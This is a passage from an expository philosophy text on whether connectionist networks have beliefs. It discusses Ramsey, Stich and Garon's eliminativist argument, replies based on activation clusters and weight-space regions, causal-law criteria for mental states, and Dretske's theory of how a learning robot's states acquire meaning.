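The philosopher William Lycan would have disagreed, because he was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense account of belief and still say that the word refers to some inner state that carries information. Ramsey and colleagues objected that by the same reasoning phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Stich soon withdrew this reply because he came to think that when a theory turns out to be seriously mistaken, there is often no fact about whether its terms refer to anything, so "there are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false. Ramsey instead argued in 2007, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, that the 1990 paper had not gone far enough, because networks of this kind contain no inner representations at all.

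## Replies that found beliefs in activations or in weights, 1990 to 1995

Ramsey, Stich and Garon had left it to their critics to find something in a distributed network that could be a belief. Several tried between 1990 and 1995. The philosopher Andy Clark looked for beliefs in the activation patterns of hidden units, and Smolensky looked for them in the weights. Others replied that common sense had never required beliefs to be separate parts of a network.

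A candidate for a belief can fail because it is absent at times when the person still has the belief, because it cannot be separated from the person's other beliefs, or because it has no effect on anything even though it is present and separate.

### Clusters of hidden patterns

In *Connectionist minds* (1990, reprinted 1995), Clark argued that Ramsey and his co-authors had compared networks at the wrong level. Two networks may hold the same information in quite different weights and still respond similarly to their inputs. Cluster analysis can find such similarities. An experimenter records the activation pattern that each input produces across the hidden units and treats it as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The analysis groups the two nearest points, then keeps merging nearby groups until all the points belong to a single tree.

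The best-known example was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn written English into speech sounds. They averaged the hidden-unit activations for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and grouped the averages by similarity into a tree, whose main division was between vowels and consonants. Networks that started from different random weights developed very different weights but much the same tree. This similarity is a direct answer to the claim that such networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe.

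Identifying beliefs with clusters of activation patterns is a weaker answer to the other objections. A network is only ever in one state belonging to a cluster, and it leaves that state when the next input arrives, so clusters do no better than single patterns as standing beliefs. Clusters are at least separate from one another, since the patterns for vowels lie in a different region from the patterns for consonants. But a category such as "vowel" is closer to a concept than to a belief, which needs a proposition as its content.

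Cluster analysis also doesn't show whether the clusters affect the network's output. Each hidden pattern does, but the tree is the experimenter's summary of many patterns recorded at different times. To test whether cluster membership has an effect, someone would have to move a pattern from one cluster to another, change nothing else and see whether the output changed to match. Thornton (1994) gave a reason for caution in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*. Jeffrey Elman had found meaningful clusters, such as nouns and verbs, in the hidden patterns of networks that predict the next word. Steven Finch and Nick Chater then obtained similar linguistic categories just by counting which words occur near which others. If the categories are already in the statistics of the text, finding them in a network's hidden patterns is poor evidence that the network uses them as categories.

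Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, asked what hidden patterns represent. The pattern for a given input changes gradually during training, which raises the question of when it begins to represent what the network is learning to recognise. If it comes to do so by degrees, this notion of representation differs from the one in the language of thought hypothesis, which does not come in degrees. Stich also asked when such a network could be said to misrepresent something. This matters for beliefs because a belief must be able to be false.

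Clark came to doubt that regions of activation space would line up with beliefs. *Dealing in Futures* describes an imaginary network in which one region represents the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. If a creature with such a network behaved in ways as complex as ours, Clark sees no clear reason to deny that the region would "answer to" the belief. But he thinks it unrealistic to expect a single network to have regions for such familiar contents. Brain damage can remove curiously specific abilities, which suggests to him that one ordinary piece of knowledge depends on many specialised networks. The states of those networks would not have the same contents as the person's beliefs. Clark concludes that perhaps only the whole organism in its surroundings bears a belief's content, in which case neither activation states nor weight states would be beliefs.

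### Regions of weight space

In *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology*, Smolensky (1995) looked for the missing common property in the weights. He argued that storing a proposition is a property of the whole list of weights, which networks with very different weights can share.

Network A, the main example from 1990, has 68 weights and 5 biases. Its 73 numbers can be treated as a single point w in a space of 73 dimensions, and training moves that point. Some points in the space make the network answer "true" to the code for "Dogs have fur", and the rest do not. For any proposition p, the points that do so form a region:

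R(p) = all w for which the network's output for the code of p is above the level that counts as "true"

A made-up network with only two weights is small enough to check by hand. It judges whether foods are safe. One input unit is on for bread and the other for butter, and both are on for bread with butter. The single output unit adds up its weighted inputs and answers "true" if the total is above 0.5. With weights w₁ and w₂, the three regions are

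R(bread is safe): w₁ > 0.5

R(butter is safe): w₂ > 0.5

R(bread with butter is safe): w₁ + w₂ > 0.5

Each region is the part of a plane on one side of a straight line. Here are four networks with different weights:

| Network | w₁, w₂ | "Bread is safe" | "Butter is safe" | "Bread with butter is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.9, true | −0.1, false | 0.8, true |
| L | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, false | 0.9, true | 1.1, true |
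| M | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7, true | 0.6, true | 1.3, true |
| N | 2.0, −1.8 | 2.0, true | −1.8, false | 0.2, false |

K and L have almost nothing in common if we compare them weight by weight. K calls bread with butter safe because of its first weight, and L does so because of its second. Yet both points lie in the same region, and the rule for that region mentions only weights and a threshold, which are terms of connectionist theory. The regions also support predictions. If w₁ and w₂ are both above 0.5, their sum is above 1, so every network that stores "Bread is safe" and "Butter is safe" also stores "Bread with butter is safe". (In this network the propositions about a single food depend on one weight each. In a distributed network every proposition would depend on many weights, but without hidden units the rules would still be sums of this kind.)

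Hidden units complicate the regions. Network A has four hidden units, which can be put in 24 orders. Reordering them, along with their connections, gives a different point in weight space but the same answers. The region for "Dogs have fur" must therefore contain all the reordered versions of each of its points, though it need not contain the points in between. The region is still well defined, but that alone does not make the predicate projectable, because any collection of networks fills some region. Smolensky's proposal works only if the regions support generalisations, as the three in the small example do.

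A region is a better candidate for a standing belief than a cluster, because a network's weights stay in the region whatever its current input is. It also allows a network to forget one thing at a time. If w₁ in network M falls from 0.7 to 0.4, M no longer stores "Bread is safe" but still stores the other two propositions. To that extent, M is like Henry in the car keys example.

Stich and Ted Warfield defended the 1990 argument in the same volume, in *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?*, a reply to Clark and Smolensky. The argument had required more than a shared property, and the objection Ramsey and colleagues made to dispositions also applies to regions. Whenever M judges bread with butter, both of its weights contribute the same amounts as before, and its weights still lie in the regions for bread and for butter. The regions therefore cannot make it true that M relied on "Bread is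 safe" today and on "Butter is safe" yesterday, which is the kind of difference common sense allows for in Clouseau.

The region for "Bread is safe" is defined as containing the weights that produce the answer "true" to that proposition, so saying that a network gave the answer because its weights lie in the region explains very little. The generalisation about bread, butter and both together is more informative, but it isn't causal either. Storing the first two propositions doesn't cause a network to store the third, because the three conditions are related by arithmetic. Smolensky's regions show that different networks can share a contentful property, and that a network can lose it without losing others, but they leave its causal role unsettled.

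### Which stored belief made the difference

Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* discusses another proposal by Clark, which doesn't require a separate state for each belief. On this proposal, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. They would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. So only the belief about the crash caused the call, however thoroughly the two beliefs are mixed together in the weights.

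Smolensky's regions give this test a definite meaning for a network. To take a belief away, move the weights the shortest distance that puts them outside its region. In network K, this means lowering w₁ from 0.9 to 0.5. The total for bread with butter drops to 0.4 and the answer changes to "false", so "Bread is safe" made a difference to K's answer. (Clark would not call K a believer in any case. He also requires that a believer grasp the concepts involved and have a conscious mental life.)

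The test gives a different result in network M. Lowering w₁ to 0.5 leaves a total of 1.1, and lowering w₂ to 0.5 instead leaves 1.2. The answer is "true" either way, so by Clark's test neither stored proposition was a cause. Stich raised this problem with the case of Clouseau. He adds that such cases are ordinary, because people often have several beliefs that would each lead them to the same conclusion.

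The objection damages Clark's test, but it is a problem for any simple counterfactual account of causes. The usual remedy is to look at what actually happened along each causal route. Common sense assumes that there are two routes in Clouseau's case, but M has only one sum, so the remedy can't be applied. Clark's test shows that a stored belief can make a difference without being a separate part of the network, but not that there is always a fact about which belief was the cause.

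Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the reasoning behind the 1990 argument more directly. They took it to rest on the principle that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offered a concrete network as a counterexample. According to Egan, the network was very simple and stored its representations in a distributed way, yet one could add or delete a single representation.

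The rose and steak network from 1986 can be used to make the same point. Its sixteen weights are the sum of a table for the rose and a table for the steak. The steak table gives the second smell unit the weights −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, and the sight of the rose is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying and adding gives

−0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0

The other three smell units also receive nothing from the steak table. So the network's response to the rose comes entirely from the memory of the rose, although both memories contributed to every connection. Subtracting the steak table would erase the memory of the steak and leave the response to the rose unchanged. The principle that Forster and Saidel attacked is therefore false as a general claim about distributed storage.

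If the network had also learned a sight that matched the rose in three of its four values, showing it the rose would add that sight's smell at half strength. Most things that people know about are more alike than the rose and the steak are in this network, and in Network A the hidden units mix the propositions further. A counterexample to the principle therefore does not show that the beliefs in a network like Network A are separable.

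William Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that no feature of their model was both causally discrete and truly distributed. A similar complaint can be made about the rose and the steak. We could describe an input by how much of the rose pattern and how much of the steak pattern it contains, instead of listing the activation values of the four sight units. In those terms, each memory has its own set of weights, and the storage is no longer distributed. But the network is the same under both descriptions, and Smolensky had shown in 1988 that laws about patterns can be as exact as laws about units when each unit simply adds up its inputs. If the steak memory is idle when the network is shown the rose, it is idle under either description. So whether storage is distributed depends partly on how we describe the network, and Ramsey needs a reason to think that only a description in terms of single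 units counts.

He conceded more about projectable predicates, where he was inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel and suggested what the 1990 paper should have said instead. The original argument's claim about causal roles therefore holds up better.

### What common sense is committed to

Another group of critics asked why failing to find beliefs in the weights or the activations should matter, rather than trying to find them there. Egan accepts that the common-sense view treats beliefs as internal causes with content, but thinks this view includes no claims about what these causes are made of or how they work. She calls her position minimalism. Her examples of common-sense generalisations are much like the mental causal laws described earlier. One is that someone who believes p, and comes to believe that if p then q, will come to believe q, all else equal. This generalisation is stated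 in terms of contents and effects, without reference to weights, activations or symbols.

Her evidence comes from psychology. Children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven, but nothing suggests that they have views about how the brain realises beliefs. In studies of how adults explain behaviour, people also cite beliefs and desires as causes, with no sign of shared opinions about the underlying mechanisms.

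Minimalism still requires that a believer's own internal states cause its behaviour. Egan describes a robot that behaves exactly like a typical human because Martian scientists operate its body by remote control. Its behaviour would fit the common-sense generalisations, but it would not be a believer.

She also argues that a belief could be a real cause even if no law of connectionist theory mentioned the state that realises it. In her comparison, molecular geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the chemical structure that realises the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biochemists traced the disease in the 1950s to a change in a single amino acid of haemoglobin, which gives the gene's effect an unusually clear chemical explanation. Her general point still holds, since many causes in one science look arbitrary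 from the standpoint of a more basic one. But a geneticist can say which stretch of DNA is the sickle-cell gene, whereas nobody could say which of Network A's states was the belief that dogs have fur.

Bogdan's *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* poses a dilemma for the 1990 argument. If common sense is committed only to some inner machinery that makes talk of beliefs true, connectionism doesn't threaten it, because a network could be that machinery. If common sense is committed to machinery that is itself divided into beliefs, connectionism could threaten it, but Bogdan finds no good evidence for that commitment.

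In his view, the ordinary concept of a thinker seems to require only that the creature solves problems and pursues goals. Introspection is no help, since spontaneous thought mostly feels like a loose flow of half-formed ideas. If we took that as evidence about our inner machinery, he says, connectionism "would win hands down". The way we describe one another's beliefs doesn't settle the question either. We can truly say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee. We also say that a woman sees a boat and that she sees that a boat is approaching, but nobody concludes that she has one visual system for objects and another for facts.

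These examples count most against the idea that beliefs have inner parts arranged like the words of a sentence, which is the version of the commitment that Bogdan mainly discusses. Ramsey's group needed only the weaker claim that one belief can be active while another is idle, and people can be committed to that without any theory of the mind's machinery. Someone who says that the kettle blew the fuse and the toaster had nothing to do with it may know nothing about wiring, but what they say is false if the two appliances cannot draw current separately. Similarly, a child who says that Clouseau worked it out from the train and had forgotten about the hotel has said something that could not be true of network M. Egan and Bogdan show that the search for beliefs need not end in separate symbols or weights, but not that any particular state of a network is present, discrete or active when someone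 has a belief.

By 1994 Clark denied that common sense has to treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent", although he had earlier accepted that individual beliefs have their own effects. He still held that a believer must have conscious experience, and he added that a creature with a concept must be able to judge that it has misapplied the concept in the past. Stich replied that his cat probably could not do that, but that his family would insist that it had beliefs. His more serious complaint was that philosophers on all sides, himself included, had tried to settle by reflection alone what ordinary people think about beliefs, which is an empirical question. He was not convinced that the existence of beliefs depends on the answer, and referred readers to his reply with Warfield on that point.

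Egan suggests that the weights and the history of learning may explain standing beliefs, and that the current pattern of activation over the hidden units may explain occurrent ones. She sees no reason to insist on a single account of both, and points out that the Classical view lacks one too. People have too many standing beliefs for each to have its own stored symbol, so Classical theorists treat many of them as dispositions, but they have not explained how such a disposition comes to play a part in thinking. A similar problem arises for networks. Suppose that Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed is a condition of his weights on Monday, and a pattern of activation on Tuesday when he questions the butler. Something must make these two states the same belief, and it cannot be a stored copy of the pattern, because the network has none.

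## The requirement that mental states fall under causal laws

Egan was willing to count an inner state as a belief if it had the right content and the effects people ordinarily expect of a belief, whatever its physical make-up. Jerry Fodor had set a similar standard in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He proposed that a science accepts beliefs and desires if it postulates states that have content, have causal powers, and largely fit the generalisations implicit in common-sense psychology. Having content here means that a belief can be true or false and a desire can be fulfilled or not.

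Fodor's conditions do not include the functional discreteness that Ramsey, Stich and Garon required, so a network could meet them without a separate part for each belief. The word "largely" also allows common sense to be wrong about much. But the conditions leave open what makes a generalisation more than a coincidence, and whether a state must have its effects because of its content.

Litch's causal-law criterion, which came nine years later, is more exact on both points. It also isn't tied to common sense, since psychologists may discover mental laws that nobody had thought of. Litch regards it as an open empirical question whether people who believe p, and that if p then q, will come to believe q, as in Egan's example. She considers it equally open whether people who believe that if p then q, and that p is false, will conclude that q is false. The second inference is a fallacy, but she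 reports that her first-year students gave her as much evidence that people make it as that they make the valid one.

### Laws that balance simplicity and strength

A causal law, as Litch defines it, has the form S1 → S2, where S1 and S2 are types of state. The arrow means that a state of type S1 is enough, as a matter of nature and not of logic, to bring about a state of type S2. One particular state causes another if the two are tokens of S1 and S2, the second follows the first, and S1 → S2 is a law. On this view nothing causes anything except as an instance of a law, which is why Litch needs the criterion. A belief that fell under no mental law would have no effects as a belief. (She also assumes, without argument, that the laws of psychology are not merely statistical.)

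To say which generalisations are laws, she adapts a proposal by the philosopher David Lewis. Truths about the world can be organised in many ways into systems of axioms and their consequences. A system that listed every fact would be strong, meaning that it contained a lot of information, but not simple, while a system of pure logic would be simple but contain no information about our world in particular. The laws of nature are the generalisations that belong to the systems with the best balance of simplicity and strength.

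Lewis required a law to belong to all of the best systems. Litch thinks this allows only the laws of basic physics, because psychological laws would be redundant if physics already determined what happens. She therefore requires a law to belong to at least one of the best systems. Chemistry and physics can then both have laws for the same reaction, and psychology and neurophysiology can both have laws for the same action. She also requires laws to hold in the possible worlds most similar to the actual one, which is how they support counterfactuals.

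Her version is permissive enough to allow two rival psychologies to be true of the same creature, but simplicity still excludes some states. Suppose that on one theory As cause Bs and Bs cause Cs, while on another As cause Cs directly. If Bs help to explain nothing else, the shorter theory is better, and Bs fall under no law. So a theorist can't make a state meet the criterion just by inserting it between a question and an answer.

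### Two sources of exceptions

Mental laws have exceptions, which Litch traces to two sources. One is competition between causes. A mental law might be that people who want to eat something, and believe it is theirs to eat, will eat it. Suppose a man wants to eat a cake he believes is his. He also wants other people's respect and believes he will get it if he gives the cake to somebody in need, so he gives it away. The law about eating still applies to him, just as the laws of motion still apply to a ball that stays put because two equal forces push it in opposite directions.

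The other source is a failure in whatever implements the mental states. If the man has a stroke as he reaches for the cake, he will not eat it, and no other belief or desire explains why. Psychology has no terms for burst blood vessels, so only a lower-level science can state the condition that failed. Smolensky's exceptions, whose causes lie among single units, would be of this kind. Litch wants to reserve "ceteris paribus" for such failures and to put all the relevant beliefs and desires into the law itself. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anyone could finish listing them. Litch admits she has no particular answer to him, but she thinks it is up to him to show that the list has no end.

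She follows Fodor in holding that laws can have exceptions, because otherwise only basic physics would have laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* gives examples from other sciences, such as the generalisations that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and that rising demand raises prices. Both have exceptions, but people still use them to explain, predict and intervene, and both support counterfactuals.

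### Why one law is not enough

Litch points out that many laws connect beliefs and desires, and that each belief or desire appears as a cause in some laws and as an effect in others. A thing has a mind only if it could take part in a large share of these laws, in its actual circumstances or in very similar ones. This requirement excludes a lectern, even though someone could explain why it stays where it is by saying that it wants to, and by adding a law that things that want to stay where they are will do so, all else equal. The lectern's supposed desire leads only to staying put, and no belief would get it to move. The requirement also excludes minds that contain only one or two thoughts. Litch draws a comparison with the Earth's biosphere, which regulates itself somewhat as an organism does but fits too few of the laws of biology to count as alive.

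She does not say how large a share is enough. A thermostat is a harder case than a lectern, because people sometimes say that it turns on the heating because it believes the room is too cold. Lipski (2016), in *Intentionality and Neuroscience*, allows such talk in a weakened sense, but says that giving a thermostat good reasons to heat the room will not change what it does.

Knoll (2015) argues in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* that many processes, including the early stages of vision, can be explained without content, because a description of the computation explains just as much. Content becomes necessary when a process can be revised in the light of anything else the creature represents. A thermostat's switch closes at a certain temperature whatever else is going on, so the temperature and the switch are enough to explain it. A person who believes that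 the room is cold may light a fire, fetch a jumper, or do nothing because guests are about to arrive. These responses have little in common except their relation to that belief. So the number of laws a state falls under seems to matter less than whether we could express those laws without mentioning its content.

### Whether content makes a difference

A state might have a content and fall under a causal law, but not have its effects because of that content. The view that such states do have their effects because of their content was called a dogma of the philosophy of mind by Bogdan (1989) in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*. Litch defends this view against two objections.

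The philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a complete neurophysiology that could predict every movement of a man climbing a ladder to fetch his hat. Its laws would refer to neurons and muscles but not to intentions. Malcolm concluded that if such a science were possible, the man would have moved as he did regardless of what he wanted. Litch replies that, by the same reasoning, chemical and neurophysiological states would not be causes either, since physics could in principle predict what chemistry and neurophysiology predict. This reasoning would also make us miss real regularities. For example, a difference in concentration across a permeable membrane tends to even out unless something supplies energy. Stated in basic physics, this law would become a vast list of cases that did not mention membranes.

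The other objection applies only to psychology. What a state is about depends partly on the surroundings and history of whoever is in it. A traveller who sees an oasis and a traveller who sees a mirage could be in the same bodily state, but only one of them is looking at an oasis. How could a difference outside their bodies affect how they move? In Dretske's example, a soprano sings a word at a pitch that shatters a glass. The glass would have shattered even if the word had meant something else or nothing.

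Litch's answer depends on which counterfactual we ask about. Let N be the physical state that sends the man up the ladder, and let M be its meaning, which concerns fetching his hat. In her labels, adapted to this case:

C1: If the man had been in state N, but N had not meant M, he would not have climbed.

C2: If the man had not been in any state that meant M, he would not have climbed.

Litch thinks that Malcolm and many others relied on C1, whose truth is unclear, and that C2 is the right one to use. The man could have lacked a state that meant M either by being in a slightly different bodily state or by being in N with a different past, so that N meant something else. Lewis's method is to consider the possibility that departs least from what actually happened. A small change in the man's nervous system departs less than a change in his whole history, so in the nearest possibility he is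 not in N, he does not climb, and C2 is true. Litch concludes only that nothing rules out laws about content, and leaves it to psychologists to find out whether there are any.

This seems to avoid the worry rather than answer it. The worry was whether N's meaning adds anything to N's physical properties, but in C2 both are different. For the soprano, Litch imagines a sound with a different meaning and everything else as nearly the same as possible, which is the sort of case that C1 is about, not C2.

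A variation on the soprano example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the stagehands at an opera house have agreed to lower the curtain when she sings a certain high C, so that the note means "lower the curtain". One night she sings it, the curtain comes down and a glass shatters. To apply C2, we consider the nearest possibility in which she makes no sound with that meaning. She could have missed the note through a small change that night, but for the note to mean something else, the stagehands would have had to make a different agreement weeks earlier. So in the nearest possibility she does not sing the note, and the glass survives. C2 therefore implies that the note's meaning helped to break the glass, which is absurd.

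C1 gives better results. If the same note had not meant "lower the curtain", the glass would still have shattered but the curtain would have stayed up. The meaning made a difference to the curtain because the agreement that gave the note its meaning also made the stagehands respond to it.

Litch could have said something similar about the man on the ladder. She adopts Dretske's theory that a state acquires its meaning through learning, as it comes to guide suitable behaviour. If N had never come to mean M, it might never have become connected to climbing, and then C1 would be true as well. Malcolm could reply that these connections (the weights, in a network) are part of the man's physical state, and that with them in place N leads to climbing whatever his past. On that reading, content explains why N came to have its effects but adds nothing to what N does when the man climbs, which is a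 smaller role than Litch wanted.

### Doubts about mental laws

Litch acknowledges that she assumes, without argument, that mental causal laws exist, and that anyone convinced otherwise will reject her analysis from the start. She thinks the success of everyday explanations in terms of beliefs supports this assumption only slightly. The results of applying her criterion depend on the assumption, so if there are no mental causal laws, no state of any neural network or human brain will meet the criterion.

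In "Mental Events" (1970), Donald Davidson argued that beliefs and desires cause actions and that wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers them, but that strict laws never use mental terms. A mental event can therefore be a cause only if it is also a physical event that falls under a physical law. One of his reasons for denying that there are strict mental laws was that we attribute beliefs by making a person come out as reasonably consistent and rational, a standard that physical descriptions do not have to meet. Litch can reply that strictness is too much to ask, since biology and chemistry lack strict laws too. But Davidson already accepted that there are useful rough generalisations about beliefs, and denied that they were causal laws. The lack of strict laws in other sciences doesn't show that he was wrong about psychology.

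Malcolm raised a different doubt. He held that the principles connecting intentions with behaviour are true a priori, so they are not laws that anyone could discover. Some definitions of belief and desire support him. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines a desire for something as a disposition to do whatever would generally achieve it if one's beliefs were true. If that is what a desire is, the definition already implies that people tend to act on their desires. Litch answers that psychology looks for laws that could have been false. No definition of belief implies, for example, that people will commit the fallacy she noticed in her students, so that fallacy would be stronger evidence for mental laws than the textbook generalisation about beliefs, desires and action.

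In a 1991 article, Stephen Schiffer objected to the phrase "ceteris paribus", or "all else equal", in psychological generalisations. An example is the generalisation that, all else equal, a person who wants a beer and believes that there is one in the fridge will go and get it. If "all else equal" stands for a definite list of conditions, nobody can complete the list, but if it means only "unless the person doesn't", the generalisation is empty. Fischer Servi reports in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* that Schiffer concluded that the standards by which we accept psychological statements do not support the idea that those statements correspond to facts.

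Fodor replied in the same issue of the journal *Mind*. Very roughly, he proposed that such a law is true if, for each physical state that could realise the belief and desire, some further condition would, together with that state, guarantee the effect. He allowed a state to lack such a condition if it has one for many other laws about the same belief and desire.

However, further conditions are easy to find. Suppose an eccentric millionaire pays people to eat salt, but only if they are thirsty. Thirst and the millionaire's offer together lead people to eat salt, and neither would do so alone. On Fodor's proposal, it could then be a law that thirsty people eat salt, all else equal. In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey suggested requiring that whatever explains an exception to a law also explain something else. If the person does not fetch the beer because they have fallen asleep, the sleep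 also explains their closed eyes and slow breathing. This requirement would at least stop a defender of the law from inventing an excuse for each exception.

Pemberton and Cartwright (2014) hold in *Ceteris Paribus Laws Need Machines to Generate Them* that the "all else equal" clause must refer to the arrangement that produces the regularity. Aspirin cures headaches, all else equal, but only if somebody with a headache and the right physiology swallows it. Similarly, a mental law would hold only for creatures with a suitable internal organisation. Litch counts this organisation among the conditions at the implementing level.

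Cummins argues in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that a system's organisation is more important than the laws. He thinks that psychological laws describe what needs explaining. In the McGurk effect, for instance, people hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to be making. Citing the effect to explain why somebody misheard a consonant only repeats the observation in general terms. Predicting something doesn't prove that we understand it either, since people predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them. Cummins thinks that psychologists mostly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language, and that they do so by breaking a capacity down into simpler ones.

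He describes two machines that multiply. The first uses the method of partial products taught in schools, and the second adds a number to itself repeatedly. Both obey the same law about content: given symbols for two numbers, they produce a symbol for the product. But the second machine takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, and the first does not. This timing suggests that the second machine goes through a series of running totals.

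This limits what the criterion can show. Both machines meet it in their inputs and outputs, though they go through different inner states in between. To learn which inner states have content, we need laws that connect those states to one another, and then an account of the mechanism that makes the laws hold.

### Generalisations that survive interventions

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), James Woodward argues that causal explanation need not rely on laws. On his account, a generalisation can explain if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates. It may have exceptions or apply to only a few systems.

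An intervention is an idealised experiment for testing whether X causes Y. It must change X in a way that should alter Y if the generalisation is right. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y. A drug trial fails these conditions if the patients know who received the drug, because hope alone may help some of them recover.

Barometers show why interventions matter. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. But if somebody fixed the needle at a series of randomly chosen readings, storms would occur as before. The regularity between needle and storm would break down, so it cannot explain the weather.

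Invariance also comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo about the relation between how far a driver presses the accelerator and how fast the car goes. The relation holds for many positions of the pedal, so the pedal's position explains the speed. It fails on a hill, in a strong wind or after a mechanic has adjusted the engine, so the explanation is shallow, but it is still an explanation. A generalisation about activation states that held only for one set of weights would likewise give a shallow but real explanation.

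If we adopt Woodward's account, the causal-law criterion is that a type of state is an intentional state type only if some generalisation connects its tokens, by their content, to other mental states or to behaviour, and would continue to hold under at least some interventions that change this content. Davidson's denial of strict laws then no longer matters much. Schiffer's question becomes easier to handle, because we don't have to complete the clause and only need to find out which changes the generalisation holds under. Some states will meet the criterion better than others. The lectern still fails it, because an experimenter could not alter anything in the lectern to make it want to leave.

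The substitute also replaces Litch's assumption with something experiments can check. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that scientific psychology already explains what people perceive or do by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered their psychological states.

But the problem with C2 returns in a new form. An intervention that removes the man's desire for his hat also changes his brain, and Malcolm could say that only the change in the brain mattered. No single experiment can settle this, but a series of them can help. We could remove the desire in several physically different ways and see whether the man stays on the ground each time. We could also leave the desire alone, make him believe that the hat is in the cellar, and see whether he goes downstairs. If his behaviour follows the contents of his beliefs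 and desires through all these changes, we can predict it from a generalisation about content but not from a description of any one brain state. In another paper, *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla uses the interventionist theory to defend content's causal role in computation. He rejects the widespread view that digital computers only manipulate symbols by their form.

Such experiments are hard to do on people. As Egan observed, beliefs come and go in small clusters. If we persuade someone that the hat is in the cellar, they may also come to believe that the cellar is unlocked, and both beliefs can then affect their behaviour. An artificial network is easier to study because experimenters can observe and alter its internal states directly, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) recommends networks as a test bed for this reason.

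Woodward's account has also met objections. *A Theory of Causation in the Social and Biological Sciences* argues that the concept of a possible intervention is too problematic to support an account of scientific laws, and replaces it with a kind of invariance that does not depend on interventions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, asks how an interventionist should choose variables. We could describe the man as wanting or not wanting his hat, or as being or not being in one of a thousand listed brain states. Interventions on either variable might change whether he climbs, so we cannot choose between the descriptions using the definition of an intervention alone. A defender of beliefs would probably say that the first description is far simpler and loses little information, which fits the balance of simplicity and information that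 Litch took from Lewis.

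## Litch's 1996 argument for activations and weights together

In her doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Litch tried to work out which states of a neural network meet the causal-law criterion for mental states. Her main question was whether connectionism and the classical view are rival theories of the mind or one theory in two vocabularies. To compare them, she needed to know which states of a network could be mental, and she concluded that only an activation state and a weight state together could be. The argument is a few pages long, and she admits that one of its steps is inconclusive. It also depends on a theory she took from Fred Dretske about how a network's states come to be about anything.

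### How a robot's state comes to mean fire

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asks where representations get their content. If someone replays a basketball move with coins on a table, the coins stand for players only because that person has decided so. The fuel gauge mentioned earlier also depends on its users, who chose to read it as a measure of fuel. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and lead them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. Dretske suggests that the magnet's function is to indicate where the safe water is, regardless of how anyone interprets it. Litch adds that if oxygen turned out to be harmless, and the magnets had really helped by leading the bacteria to iron that they feed on, then the magnet would have meant "food this way" all along.

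Dretske holds that a belief requires learning by the individual. He does not credit the bacteria with beliefs, because evolution settled what the magnet does before any individual bacterium existed. Suppose an internal state R indicates a condition to which the creature needs to fit its behaviour. If learning makes R a cause of suitable behaviour because R indicates that condition, R comes to mean that the condition is present.

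Litch imagines a robot to show how a network could meet these requirements. A camera and a microphone supply the network's input, its output moves the robot, and its weights start at small random values. Built-in detectors measure how favourable the robot's surroundings are, and after each move the robot receives a positive signal if they have improved and a negative one if they have got worse. Nobody tells it which move would have been right. One detector, a thermometer, gives a value of 3 for air between 60 and 75 °F, 2 for air a little colder or warmer, and less for more extreme temperatures.

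The robot's first meeting with a fire might go like this:

| Robot's move | Air temperature | Thermometer's value | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the fire | Falls from 62 °F to 58 °F | 3, then 2 | Negative |
| Towards the fire | Rises above 60 °F | 2, then 3 | Positive |
| Closer to the fire | Rises above 75 °F | 3, then 2 | Negative |

The learning rule changes the weights so that, when its input is similar, the robot is less likely to repeat a move that led to a negative signal and more likely to repeat one that led to a positive signal. A nearby fire fills more of the picture and sounds louder, so the robot can learn to approach a distant fire and back away from a close one. Because other things in view differ from one fire to the next while the effect on the thermometer stays the same, the robot's movements come to depend, over many encounters, only on how the fire looks and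 sounds. The network now has an internal state, R, that occurs when there is a fire and guides the robot to a comfortable distance, so on Dretske's theory R means fire.

Litch argues that R's content is its own, even though an engineer chose the camera, the detectors and the learning rule. She compares the robot to a person born with a normal brain but no working senses, who receives an artificial eye. A doctor chose the eye, but the person can still learn to see things for themselves. In both cases, she argues, the content belongs to the learner because the state got its causal role from the learner's own history.

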